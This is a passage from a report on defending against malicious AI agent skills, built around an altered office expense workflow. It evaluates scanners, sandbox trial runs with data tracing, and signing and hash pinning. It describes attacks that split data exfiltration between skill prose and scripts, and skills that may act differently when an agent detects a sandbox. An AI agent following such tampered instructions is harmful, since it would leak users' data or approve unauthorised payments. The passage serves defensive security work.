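A judge would probably flag the outside address in the expense workflow. It has less basis for flagging a missing approval or a 1,000-dollar limit unless somebody gives it the office's policy.

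### Program analysis across prose and code

The judge's answer also depends on which model it uses. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, tried to reduce this dependence by having the model translate the skill and leaving the verdict to fixed rules. Their program, SCS, has four stages:

1. It divides SKILL.md into steps. A language model translates each step that does something relevant to security into one or more simple commands, such as "read this file" or "send this data to that address". Explanations and formatting advice produce no commands.
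2. It links these commands to the skill's scripts in one graph, which shows where each piece of data comes from and where it goes.
3. It labels the data by how trustworthy its source is, how sensitive it is and what it could be used to do, and carries these labels along the links.
4. It applies fixed rules to the result, for example that sensitive data must not reach an untrusted address.

This approach suits attacks split between text and code. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a presentation skill, similar to the one Schmotz and colleagues altered, with a backup script that uploads the user's file to an outside server. The graph connects the presentation to that server.

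In a test on 117 malicious and 117 benign skills, SCS caught 95.2% of the malicious ones, averaged over five language models. Its accuracy and precision imply that it also flagged about 24% of the benign ones. Its average accuracy of 85.6% was the highest in the comparison. AI-Infra-Guard came second, at 83.1%.

That lead comes entirely from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, with which AI-Infra-Guard caught 61.5% of the malicious skills and SCS caught 95.7%. Averaged over the other four models, AI-Infra-Guard was slightly more accurate, at 86.4% against 85.9%. So the main benefits of SCS seem to be that it works with a weaker model and uses about a quarter as many tokens.

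The translation was correct for 92.5% to 94.5% of 400 sampled steps, depending on the model. SCS can also miss actions outside its list of commands, and addresses and file names that a script generates only when it runs. In the expense workflow, it could trace the payment file to the outsider's address. But its rules are designed to catch dangerous flows of data, and raising the limit or removing the approval doesn't create one.

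### Trial runs

A trial run tests the skill with a real agent in a sandbox. A simple version could raise an alarm whenever the skill opened a sensitive file or contacted an outside address, but many honest skills do both. Ji and colleagues' SkillDetonate checks whether data from the file reaches the address:

1. When the agent or a script opens a file from a list of sensitive ones, SkillDetonate supplies a unique marker in place of the contents.
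2. If a program reads marked data, SkillDetonate treats everything the program writes afterwards as marked. Compressing or encrypting the data doesn't break the trail.
3. If the marker appears in the agent's own output, SkillDetonate knows which file it came from, because the marker exists nowhere else.
4. SkillDetonate raises an alarm if marked data goes to an address that nobody has approved. It also does so if the skill writes outside its permitted folders or runs a program from an untrusted source.

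When the skill writes new instructions for itself during the run, SkillDetonate also passes those to the agent to observe their effects. Ji and colleagues also found that disguised skills often pass scanners that only read files.

SkillDetonate caught 97% of synthetic attacks and flagged 2% of benign test items. Without the tracing, it caught almost as many attacks but flagged 16% of the benign items. The 2% is 3 out of 150 items, which were three versions each of 50 skills, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower. SkillDetonate also caught 87% of 622 real malicious skills, after Ji and colleagues had left out another 81 whose attacks they couldn't reproduce in their sandbox.

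Most of the real skills it missed contained a harmful step that the agent read but didn't carry out. Others needed a server or an account that wasn't available, and a few ran out of time. A clean trial run therefore doesn't show that a skill is safe. A skill may also behave differently if the agent can tell it is in a sandbox.

Truong-Le and colleagues addressed part of this problem by recording what the agent refused to do. Their sandbox agent skips dangerous actions but logs each one and the location of the instruction in the skill. A language model then uses this log to judge the skill. With the skill's text alone, the model caught 54 of 80 malicious skills and flagged 21 of 60 benign ones. With the log, it caught 63 and flagged 5. Adding the results of static rules raised the number caught to 68, without more false alarms.

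To use SkillDetonate on the expense workflow, the office would have to add the payment file to the list of sensitive files and the accounts department to the approved addresses. SkillDetonate could then catch the copy sent to an outsider. The other three edits break none of its rules, but the office could expose them by running the workflow on test receipts for 90, 640 and 1,200 dollars and having a test manager refuse every request. Only the 90-dollar claim should reach accounts. If the approval step is missing or comes after payment, both larger claims will also reach accounts. If the limit is 1,000 dollars, the 640-dollar claim will reach accounts. The office should run the test several times.

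### When scanners disagree

ClawHub runs three scanners on its skills, and their results rarely match. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues) compared them on 67,453 skills collected on 31 May 2026. VirusTotal flagged 7.75%, a set of static rules flagged 6.57%, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector flagged 48.71%. SkillSpector uses rules and a language model to look for risky abilities and poor disclosure, so a flag from it doesn't necessarily mean the skill is malicious.

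Any two scanners agreed on at most 10.4% of the skills that either flagged. All three flagged the same skill in only 0.69% of cases, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by just one scanner.

These figures exaggerate the disagreement with SkillSpector. It flagged 32,856 skills and the static rules flagged 4,434, so the overlap would have been only 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that the rules did. It flagged 79% of the skills that the rules flagged. VirusTotal and the static rules are a better test because they flagged similar numbers of skills, and their overlap was 6.5% out of a possible 85%.

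Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, argue that the scanners disagree because they look for different things. They point out that VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills that ClawHub had judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged only 6.8%. But SkillSpector had no result for 192 of those skills, and it flagged the other 14. The 6.8% therefore reflects missing data and is almost no evidence of what SkillSpector looks for.

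There is better evidence for their explanation. One skill copies meeting notes to the user's computer using the login of an app that is already open. SkillSpector gave it the highest risk score, while ClawHub rated it clean. Both assessments are reasonable, because the skill has a lot of access and openly describes what it does. Guo and colleagues' results also show that VirusTotal detects delivered malware but misses most other attacks.

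Differences in what scanners look for can't explain all the disagreement, though, because the language-model scanners in Guo and colleagues' test wrongly flagged between 15% and 37% of popular skills. Koc and colleagues' data can't show how much of the disagreement on ClawHub is error, because a language model produced ClawHub's verdicts, partly from the same scanners' results, and the team hasn't yet published any human labels. Until it does, a flag from only one scanner could be a false alarm or a problem that the other two don't look for.

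### What an alarm is worth

Malicious skills are a small minority in most collections, so even a good test mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose a registry has 30,000 skills and 100 of them are malicious, or 1 in 300, which is within the range of published counts. A test with SkillDetonate's rates of 97% detection and 2% false alarms would give:

- real alarms: 100 × 0.97 = 97
- false alarms: 29,900 × 0.02 = 598
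- share of alarms that are real: 97 / (97 + 598) = 97 / 695 ≈ 14%

About six in seven alarms are false, but a reviewer now has 695 skills to check instead of 30,000. At ten minutes each, that is about three weeks of full-time work instead of more than two years. Only 3 of the 29,305 skills that passed are malicious, or about 1 in 10,000.

The 14% depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. Three false alarms in 150 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 6%, which would put the share of real alarms anywhere from 44% down to 5%. At the rates Guo and colleagues' test found for Sentry's full version, the registry would get about 7,100 alarms, and 1.4% of them would be real. At VirusTotal's rates, it would get about 50 alarms, and 42% would be real, but it would miss 78 of the 100 malicious skills.

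Zhao and colleagues tried something close to this in practice. They ran SCS on 66,157 ClawHub skills and got 2,473 candidates. After trial runs and a manual review, they confirmed 627 as malicious, about a quarter. But 572 of these came from three publishers who had uploaded skills in bulk. Of the other 1,901 candidates, 55 were malicious, or about 3%, so a reviewer looking for anything other than a known campaign would have had to check about 35 candidates for each malicious skill.

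### What registries and organisations do

ClawHub screens skills before listing them. The three scanners run first, and then a language model uses their results, along with information about the skill and its publisher, to label the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. "Suspicious" means users should review the skill before trusting it. In Koc and colleagues' data, 61.9% of skills were clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. One suspicious skill, written by a well-known OpenClaw maintainer, controls Roku television devices. It does its job but can also accept commands through channels that its description doesn't properly disclose.

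A user who sees this label on more than a third of the registry may well start to ignore it, so the reasons for it are more useful. ClawHub's review pages explain individual findings, including those it considers harmless. On skills.sh, Snyk's *ai-agent-workflow* (2026) warns that a skill fetches public recipe pages that could change what the agent does. It rates the risk as medium and doesn't call the skill malicious. A user can check who runs those pages or decide not to let the skill fetch them.

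ClawHub rescans skills daily. The rescans can catch malware that antivirus companies identify only after a skill is listed, but they can't detect changes to a page the skill links to.

Organisations seem to publish little about how they approve workflows internally. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, guidance from May 2026 based on advice from NVIDIA's security testers, recommends that agents be able to read skills and configuration files but never edit them. Only a person should change these files, by hand, and an approval prompt shouldn't be able to override that rule. The guidance also says that approving a sensitive action once shouldn't authorise it for later runs.

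Dartmouth also warns that developers who have to approve everything start clicking without reading, and recommends keeping human review for unusual or risky actions. Users could likewise stop reading the instructions that goose now shows for a new recipe, especially if they open several a day. The office could require a second employee to approve changes to the expense workflow's spending limit, approval step or addresses, but not spelling corrections. It would have to mark the lines that need approval in advance, because raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 dollars adds a single zero and could easily pass for a minor correction.

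## Provenance: signatures, pinned versions and records of origin

After a second employee approves the expense workflow, the office still needs to confirm that the agent is running the approved text on Friday. It can do this with provenance, which is verifiable information about who made a workflow, what they made it from, and whether it has changed since. Because a provenance check doesn't evaluate what the text says, it can catch a changed number that every scanner would miss, but it will also pass a harmful workflow whose records are valid.

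### Four questions about a workflow's origin

| Question | Mechanism | What a successful check establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Who published it? | Digital signature tied to an identity | Somebody with the publisher's key signed these exact files |
| Is it the version that somebody approved? | Hash and pinned version | The files are identical to the approved ones |
| What was it built from? | Build attestation | A named system produced the files from the listed inputs |
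| Who reviewed it? | Signed review record, kept in a log | A named person approved these exact files on a certain date |

A publisher computes a digital signature from the files with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If the files change, the check fails. Something, such as a certificate or a list of trusted publishers, also has to connect the key to a name. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a loader with such a list, which sets the highest level of clearance each publisher may sign for. The loader rejects a skill if its signer isn't on the list or the signature doesn't match, and it accepts no new skills until the next session. Somebody still has to decide which names belong on the list, because the person behind the imitation Paperclip skills could have validly signed them under the imitation's name.

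A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value, and in practice nobody can make a different file with the same value. Pinning means recording the hash of one exact version and refusing anything else. A version label alone is weaker, because the publisher can usually attach it to new files. Lullabot's *Always pin GitHub Actions to a commit hash* (2026) describes a March 2025 attack on tj-actions/changed-files, a component that many projects used in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. The attacker moved an existing version label to malicious code. Projects that used that label ran the code automatically and exposed their credentials. A project that had pinned the hash would have kept the old code.

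An attestation is a signed statement from the system that built a file, giving the file's hash, its source material and how it was built. in-toto is an open format for such statements, and SLSA defines levels for how well a build system protects them from tampering. An attestation adds little to a hand-written expense workflow, which has no build process to record. It would be more useful for a learned workflow, where it could list the runs, model and instructions that went into it, alongside the signed trajectories that Li and colleagues proposed. In the Amazon Q case, an attestation would have correctly shown that Amazon's own system built the release from Amazon's repository. That could have helped investigators trace the bad code, but it wouldn't have stopped the release.

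A review record is also a signed statement, in which a reviewer gives the workflow's hash, the date and what they checked. If the office keeps these statements in a log that only allows additions, nobody can quietly backdate or withdraw one. Sigstore, a free service for software publishers, runs a public log of this kind. Publishers who use it don't have to guard a key for years. They sign in with an existing account, receive a certificate that lasts a few minutes and sign the files, and Sigstore records the signature in the log. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) proposes a similar service for skills but lists it as future work.

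### Raising the limit in an approved workflow

For the expense workflow, a hash check takes three steps:

1. When the second employee approves the workflow, the office computes the hash of everything in its folder, *h*.
2. The office stores *h* somewhere that neither the agent nor the people who can edit the folder can change.
3. Before each run, the harness computes the hash again and continues only if H(current folder) = *h*.

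If somebody raises the limit from 100 to 1,000 dollars, the workflow's hash changes to an unrelated value, so the comparison fails and the harness stops before the agent opens a receipt. With SHA-256, a common hash function that produces 64 characters, the hash of the text "100" alone begins with ad573668, and the hash of "1000" begins with 40510175.

The check would also fail if someone removed the approval step, reordered the steps, added an outside address or even corrected a spelling mistake. The hash shows only that the file is different, so the office also needs the approved copy to find out what changed.

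An integrity check has to cover the whole skill folder. OWASP's *AST02 — Supply Chain Compromise* includes a short sample program that hashes only SKILL.md, so an attacker could change a script in the same folder and still pass the check. The same guidance calls for signatures that cover SKILL.md and every resource file it declares. The harness should also hash the exact text it is about to give the model, because if it checks the file and then reads it again from disk, somebody could change the file between the two reads.

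### Problems that a valid check doesn't reveal

Pinning a workflow keeps the agent following it even if it was malicious when somebody approved it, because it will still match its hash every time it runs. The same is true of the workflow that an agent learned from 15 Fridays of small claims, which doesn't mention the manager.

A thief who has a publisher's private key can sign a malicious update that passes the signature check. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) says all signed software has this weakness, even with Sigstore and SLSA. Sigstore leaves no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the publisher's account can still sign updates as the publisher. The real publisher can then check the public log for releases they didn't make.

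Once they notice, they need a way to cancel the signature. OWASP asks registries to support cancelling a key, a single version or a whole publisher, and asks agent programs to check the list of cancellations whenever they load a skill. To avoid a network request each time, a program can keep a copy of the list for a limited period. If it keeps the copy for a day, the thief's skill can keep loading for up to a day after the cancellation. A shorter period reduces that delay but makes the Friday run depend more on the list's server, and the office must decide in advance whether an unreachable server should stop everyone's expenses.

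A skill's hash covers the address of a link but not the page at that address. AIR could therefore have signed and pinned its demonstration skill before replacing the documentation page, and every check would still have passed. OWASP says that integrity controls cannot pin or verify such outside documentation. An author can copy the page into the skill's folder so that the hash covers it, but must then keep the copy up to date.

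### What the skill format and installers support

The Agent Skills specification, the open standard behind SKILL.md, has no signatures or version locks. A September 2026 copy in Public Agent Wiki's *Agent Skills specification (SKILL.md format, verbatim)* lists six fields for the top of the file: name, description, license, compatibility, metadata and allowed-tools. Agent Skills' *Specification* includes a version number only as an example of what an author might put under metadata, which is free text. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the specification "quite heavily under-specified". Pico's *Agent Skills Has No Integrity Layer. We Built One* points out that a skill's recipient can't use these fields to tell whether the files are still as the publisher wrote them. Pico is promoting a product that fills this gap, but the list of fields supports the claim.

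The programs that install skills have added some of what the format lacks. In April 2026, GitHub released a public preview of gh skill, a command that installs skills from GitHub repositories into Copilot, Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and other agents (GitHub, 2026). A user can pin a skill to a release or to one exact commit (a saved state of the repository, identified by a hash), and updates then skip that skill. Publishers can make releases immutable, so that even repository administrators can't change them afterwards. According to GitHub's *gh skill install*, if the user doesn't pin a version, the command installs the latest release, or the newest files if the repository has no releases.

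gh skill writes the skill's origin and the hash of its source folder into SKILL.md itself. The record therefore stays with the skill when somebody copies it to another project, but anyone who can edit the skill can also edit the record. According to GitHub's *gh skill update*, the update command compares this recorded hash with the publisher's current version. If a colleague raised the limit in the office's installed copy, the recorded hash would stay the same, and the command would apparently report nothing unless the publisher had also changed something.

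Skills CLI, the tool for skills.sh, works in a similar way. Its documentation describes two lock files, which list installed skills and their hashes. The project lock file contains a SHA-256 hash of every file's name and contents, except for a few excluded folders such as the one for JavaScript dependencies. A team can share this lock file with the project's code. The documented purpose of the hash in the user-wide lock file is to find updates, by comparing it with the latest copy Skills CLI gets from the source. Neither use involves checking the skill each time an agent loads it.

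ClawHub's tool does check the installed files. According to a May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *CLI*, the update command computes a fingerprint of the local copy and, by default, refuses to overwrite a copy that matches no published version. This would reveal the colleague's edit, but only when somebody ran an update, and by then the agent could have followed the altered workflow for months. Users can pin a skill and note the reason. For plugins and other packages, the tool also checks a SHA-256 hash when it downloads them. Neither its documentation nor GitHub's announcement of gh skill mentions publisher signatures on skills.

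In Claude Code, skills can also come in plugins, which users install from catalogues called marketplaces. According to Anthropic's documentation, a marketplace can pin a plugin to a particular version or commit. Rubinlake's *Claude Code Plugin Marketplace Trial*, a consultancy's summary, confirms that the pin can be a full commit hash. Codex users can pin skills with the installer gh skill, which applies the pin to updates but doesn't control what Codex reads from the skill folder.

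Some smaller projects are stricter. Bernstein's skills catalogue blocks unsigned entries unless the operator overrides the block, in which case it logs that the installation had no verified signer. *OpenClaw Signet*, an add-on listed on ClawHub, hashes installed skills and reports any changed, added or removed files. ClawHub's scan labels the add-on suspicious because of its powerful abilities, so users have to trust a flagged skill to check their other skills.

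A draft from the internet company Cloudflare would let any website publish an index of its skills with a hash for each one. *Agent Skills discovery*, from specification.website, tells developers to download each skill and check that its hash matches the one in the index. This should catch a damaged download or an altered copy on another server. But whoever controls the website can change the skill and its hash together, so an office would still need its own record of the version it approved.

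### Compiled workflows and company-wide limits

GitHub Agentic Workflows has the most complete pinning of these systems. A developer writes the procedure in Markdown, a simple text format. GitHub explains that a compiler then turns it into a .lock.yml file that GitHub Actions runs. The compiler also pins the components, called actions, to exact commits, according to GitHub's description of the architecture. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes the aim as separating open-ended authoring from governed execution. In *Security Best Practices*, GitHub advises users to read the compiled file to see the workflow's real permissions and operations, and to treat prompt templates as code.

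Pinning components does not affect what the model does with an outsider's comment, which was the weakness behind the attacks Fendley and colleagues found. Nesbitt (2025) also explains that pinning an action fixes only its outer file, so the action may still fetch further components by a label their publisher can move. In March 2026, GitHub (2026) announced plans for a list inside each workflow that would lock these nested components too. Any mismatch would stop the run before it starts.

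Administrators can impose some of this on everyone. Since August 2025, GitHub (2025) has let them require pinned commits in Actions workflows and block particular components or versions. Anthropic's Claude Code has a setting that restricts which plugin marketplaces users can add. A setting of the same name entered public preview for Copilot's command-line tool and the code editor VS Code in June 2026 (GitHub, 2026). An approved marketplace can still contain a bad plugin, and these settings presumably don't stop someone from copying a skill folder into place by hand.

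| Mechanism | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signature or version lock in the Agent Skills specification | Absent |
| Publisher signatures on skills in gh skill, Skills CLI and ClawHub's tool | Absent from their documentation |
| Pinned skills through gh skill, for Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and others | Deployed, as a public preview |
| Folder hashes in Skills CLI, to find updates | Deployed |
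| Pinned skills and a check of local files at update in ClawHub's tool | Deployed |
| Plugins tied to a commit, and limits on marketplaces, in Claude Code | Deployed |
| Limits on marketplaces in Copilot's command-line tool and VS Code | Deployed, as a public preview |
| Pinned components in GitHub Agentic Workflows | Deployed |
| Locks on nested components in GitHub Actions | Proposed |
| Hashes in a website's index of skills | Proposed |
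| OWASP's common skill format with a signature and a hash | Proposed |

OWASP recommends much more than the registries provide. Its *Agentic Skills Top 10*, which reached version 1.0 on 17 August 2026 according to *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile*, covers signing and pinning. In the June draft, OWASP asked users to pin every skill to a hash and refuse unsigned updates, and asked companies to have a person approve each update. OWASP also wants registries to keep a public log of everything they publish, update or delete. OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0* proposes fields for a hash and a signature, and recommends the signature for production use.

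*SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, also recommends signatures and pinned versions. OWASP (2025) lists supply-chain weaknesses among its top ten risks for AI agents in general, and Aikido, a security company, includes poisoned prompt templates in its summary of that risk. OWASP also cites Trail of Bits, another security company, which recommends that companies run an internal marketplace and control who can publish there. Registries don't have to follow any of this guidance, so for now an office that wants signed and approved workflows has to organise most of the signing and approval itself.

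### What happened with office macros

Microsoft Office has faced a similar problem since the 1990s, when viruses began to spread through macros in Word documents. Office 2000 let authors sign their macros, and administrators could restrict users to macros from trusted publishers. But most organisations had useful macros that nobody had signed. Later versions usually showed a warning by default, with a button to enable the macro, and attackers wrote documents that told people to press it.

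Windows also began marking files that came from the internet. From 2010, Office opened marked documents in a restricted, read-only view, which users could leave with a click. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in marked files by default and remove the button that let users enable them with one click. The change began reaching users that spring. Microsoft withdrew it in July after complaints and resumed it later that month. Macros from a publisher the organisation had already chosen to trust could still run.

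The email-security company Proofpoint reported that attackers' use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022. The block hadn't reached most users by then, so it can't be the only cause of the fall. Attackers may have been preparing for it, and Microsoft had also switched off an older type of macro by default in January 2022. Many attackers moved to disk images, archives and shortcut files. Some of these also helped attackers because Windows didn't pass the mark on to the files inside.

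This history suggests that optional signatures and warnings people can click through provide limited protection, and that a restrictive default can push attackers to change their methods. It also supports marking files by origin, provided the mark survives copying. Such marking requires no judgement about a file's content. Signatures also have to cover everything that matters. Microsoft once had to replace its format for signed macros because someone could alter a signed project without invalidating the signature. A skill signature that covered SKILL.md but not its scripts would have the same weakness.

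Someone who signs a tested macro can reasonably expect it to behave the same way for the next user. Signing a skill gives less assurance, because an agent interprets the skill afresh on each run. Adversa AI, a security company, argues that package security assumes code that people can hash, sign and compare, whereas a skill is prose. People can hash and sign prose just as easily, but doing so fixes only the wording, not how an agent interprets it.

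*Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that skills have no formal statement of their side effects or the conditions they need, and cites a result in which a mismatched model alone reduced task performance by 15%. The paper proposes that each skill carry a signed-off list of the models and tools it works with, which the agent program would enforce when it loads the skill. For the expense workflow, the review record could name the model, the harness version and the permissions used in the trial run. If the office changed the model, it would have to repeat the trial run even though the workflow's hash was the same.

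Microsoft could also change the default for nearly everyone because it controlled both Office and Windows. Pico counts more than 35 agent programs that load SKILL.md files, with no single company in charge. Most people who received a document by email didn't need its macros, whereas people use a public skill registry specifically to run procedures that strangers wrote.

### Costs of pinning and signing

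Pinning delays fixes as well as attacks. Both gh skill and ClawHub's tool skip pinned skills during updates, so a skill with a known flaw stays in place until somebody acts, and OWASP lists attackers exploiting such delays as a risk. Lullabot uses Renovate, a program that proposes a new pin whenever the publisher moves a version label. This keeps pins current, but in an attack like the one on tj-actions, Renovate would propose the malicious commit. The project's safety then depends on how well someone reviews the proposed change, and pinning offers almost no protection if the project accepts these changes automatically.

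An office could also wait a fixed time before installing any new version, hoping someone else finds any problem first. In the Paperclip campaign, a seven-day wait would have kept out the two malicious PyPI packages but not necessarily the skills, which stayed up for three weeks.

Signing is harder for small authors than for large companies. Sigstore provides free certificates and removes most of the work of managing keys, but its public log can show the email address a publisher signed in with, which some hobbyists would rather keep private. Approved marketplaces are probably a bigger barrier. A company can add Amazon's or Google's official skills to its approved list with little discussion, while an unknown author of an equally good skill has to persuade each company separately or get into a marketplace that many of them accept. Some of the 2022 complaints about macros came from people in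 a similar position, whose legitimate files had stopped working.

Users may also read "signed" as "safe". GitHub promises "the same guarantees you expect from package managers" in its announcement of gh skill, but warns at the end that it hasn't verified the skills and that they may contain hidden instructions or malicious scripts. The guarantees concern only versions and origin, but a user who sees a pinned release from a named publisher could easily assume that somebody has checked it. A more useful label for the expense workflow would name its author, the employee who approved it, the approval date and the model they tested it with, and list any outside pages that the approval didn't cover.
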